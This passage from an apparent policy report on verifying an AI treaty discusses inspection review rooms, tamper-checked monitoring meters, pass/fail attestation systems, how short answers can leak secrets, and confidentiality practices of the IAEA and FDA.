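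Inspectors have to travel to a review room, which remote monitoring was meant to avoid. Once there, they can't easily consult a colleague at home, and they have to assume that the host sees which files they open. If the host can strike out parts of their notes, it may remove the evidence of a violation. The agreement could at least guarantee inspectors the right to leave with the hash of any disputed file, so that they could recognise the file if the host produced it later.

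Both sides could also examine the monitoring devices before anyone installs them. Iranian officials examined a sample IAEA camera before the agency reinstalled its cameras at Karaj. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, watch the devices being made, scan the finished ones and take apart a random sample.

For example, the inspectorate might bring ten identical meters. The host would choose five to dismantle, and inspectors would install the other five without leaving the host alone with them. If the inspectorate had hidden a transmitter in one meter, the host would have a 50% chance of dismantling that meter. If all ten contained transmitters, the host would find one as long as its experts could recognise it.

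The inspectorate loses five meters and some secrecy this way. A host that knows exactly how a meter works can look for ways to fool it. Requiring a simple design may also rule out the most informative instruments. Baker and colleagues expect full scanning and disclosure to be harder for the chips that analyse the data than for the sensors that collect it.

### Systems that report only a yes or no

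A computer inside the lab could run the agreed checks and send out only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues note that such a short answer leaves little room to extract secrets, even if the host can't see the test questions. The software could also let the inspectorate's tests run the model without letting them read individual weights. If zero-knowledge proofs became fast enough, they could provide similar answers without a trusted computer.

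Even short answers can reveal a secret when combined. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so an inspectorate that could choose its questions freely could use ten to find the share of computer code in a lab's training data to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The two sides should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a model can convey this way. A small model asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem it was working on. On the easier sets of problems, it then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had first failed and the larger model could solve. In a control experiment, the small model answered its own questions, and its success rate was within six percentage points of the rate with the larger model's answers on seven of the eight sets. Most of the improvement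 probably came from the extra thinking, so the experiment is weak evidence that a few answers reveal much.

The inspectorate would mainly lose the ability to investigate. A "fail" might mean a violation, a software fault or a badly designed check, and the inspectorate couldn't tell which without seeing more. It would also have little to show other governments if the host denied the violation. The agreement could require the host to open the underlying records in a review room after any "fail". An honest lab would normally pass, so it would reveal very little.

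### How existing inspectorates protect secrets

The IAEA encrypts its cameras' data and keeps its most sensitive work at headquarters. During the 2020 lockdown, a new secure computer system let staff do some of that work from home, but the IAEA kept the rest at headquarters even though this slowed its planning of how to inspect each state.

FDA generally does not record livestreams, and it tells the company before making any recording. It also provides a secure way to send records, which US confidentiality laws then protect. But members of the public can request FDA's written list of possible violations, and FDA may release it after removing protected information. A government is unlikely to let a rival country's courts decide which of its lab's secrets to remove from released documents, so an AI treaty would probably need its own confidentiality rules.

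These rules only help if the host trusts the inspectorate to follow them. Iran has alleged that inspection data helped the countries that attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Grossi called such claims an "absurd narrative" and said the IAEA does not share confidential inspection information with any state, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

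Outsiders can't easily settle whether anyone leaked information, because it is very hard to prove that nobody did. The attackers may not have needed a leak. The IAEA's regular reports gave the size of Iran's uranium stocks, and before the strikes the agency had counted 125 full-sized groups of linked centrifuges at the three declared enrichment plants. An attacker could use figures like these to judge what was worth bombing, though Israel and the United States also had their own intelligence. Even if Grossi's denial is true, Iran could still have a reason to worry about what inspectors publish.

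An AI inspectorate could report only whether the country as a whole had complied, without publishing the number of chips in each building. Other governments would then find it harder to check the inspectorate's reasoning.

### Would a rival prefer a link or a visit?

A rival state might accept a monitoring link more readily than on-site inspections because no foreign officials would enter its most important buildings. Its security service could examine the equipment in advance, limit what it sends, and unplug it in an emergency. An inspector on site might see something that nobody meant to reveal, and the host couldn't undo that.

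Unlike a visit, though, a link runs day and night, including during a crisis, when a host most wants to hide the condition of its facilities. A flaw in one device would probably exist in every copy, and Baker and colleagues worry that someone could sabotage many connected devices at once by sending them a message. An escort can stop a visitor who wanders off, but security staff might not notice a hacked device for months.

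Hosts' behavior so far is only weak evidence either way. Iran had many of the IAEA's cameras removed in 2022 but kept admitting inspectors. That may be only because it had no legal duty to keep those cameras. Anthropic gave METR's team office space and company hardware, which suggests the lab felt safer with outsiders working inside its own systems. But Anthropic had invited METR, and a rival's officials would worry the lab far more.

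The secrets a monitoring link could expose probably depend on what it carries. A slow, one-way feed of seal reports and power totals reveals little, so a rival should find it easier to accept than a team of foreign experts in the building. A read-only account that opens training code and settings would probably be harder to accept than a supervised visit, because someone could copy in minutes what a visitor would struggle to remember. But the account would provide much better evidence than the feed would of whether the lab had run its safety tests.
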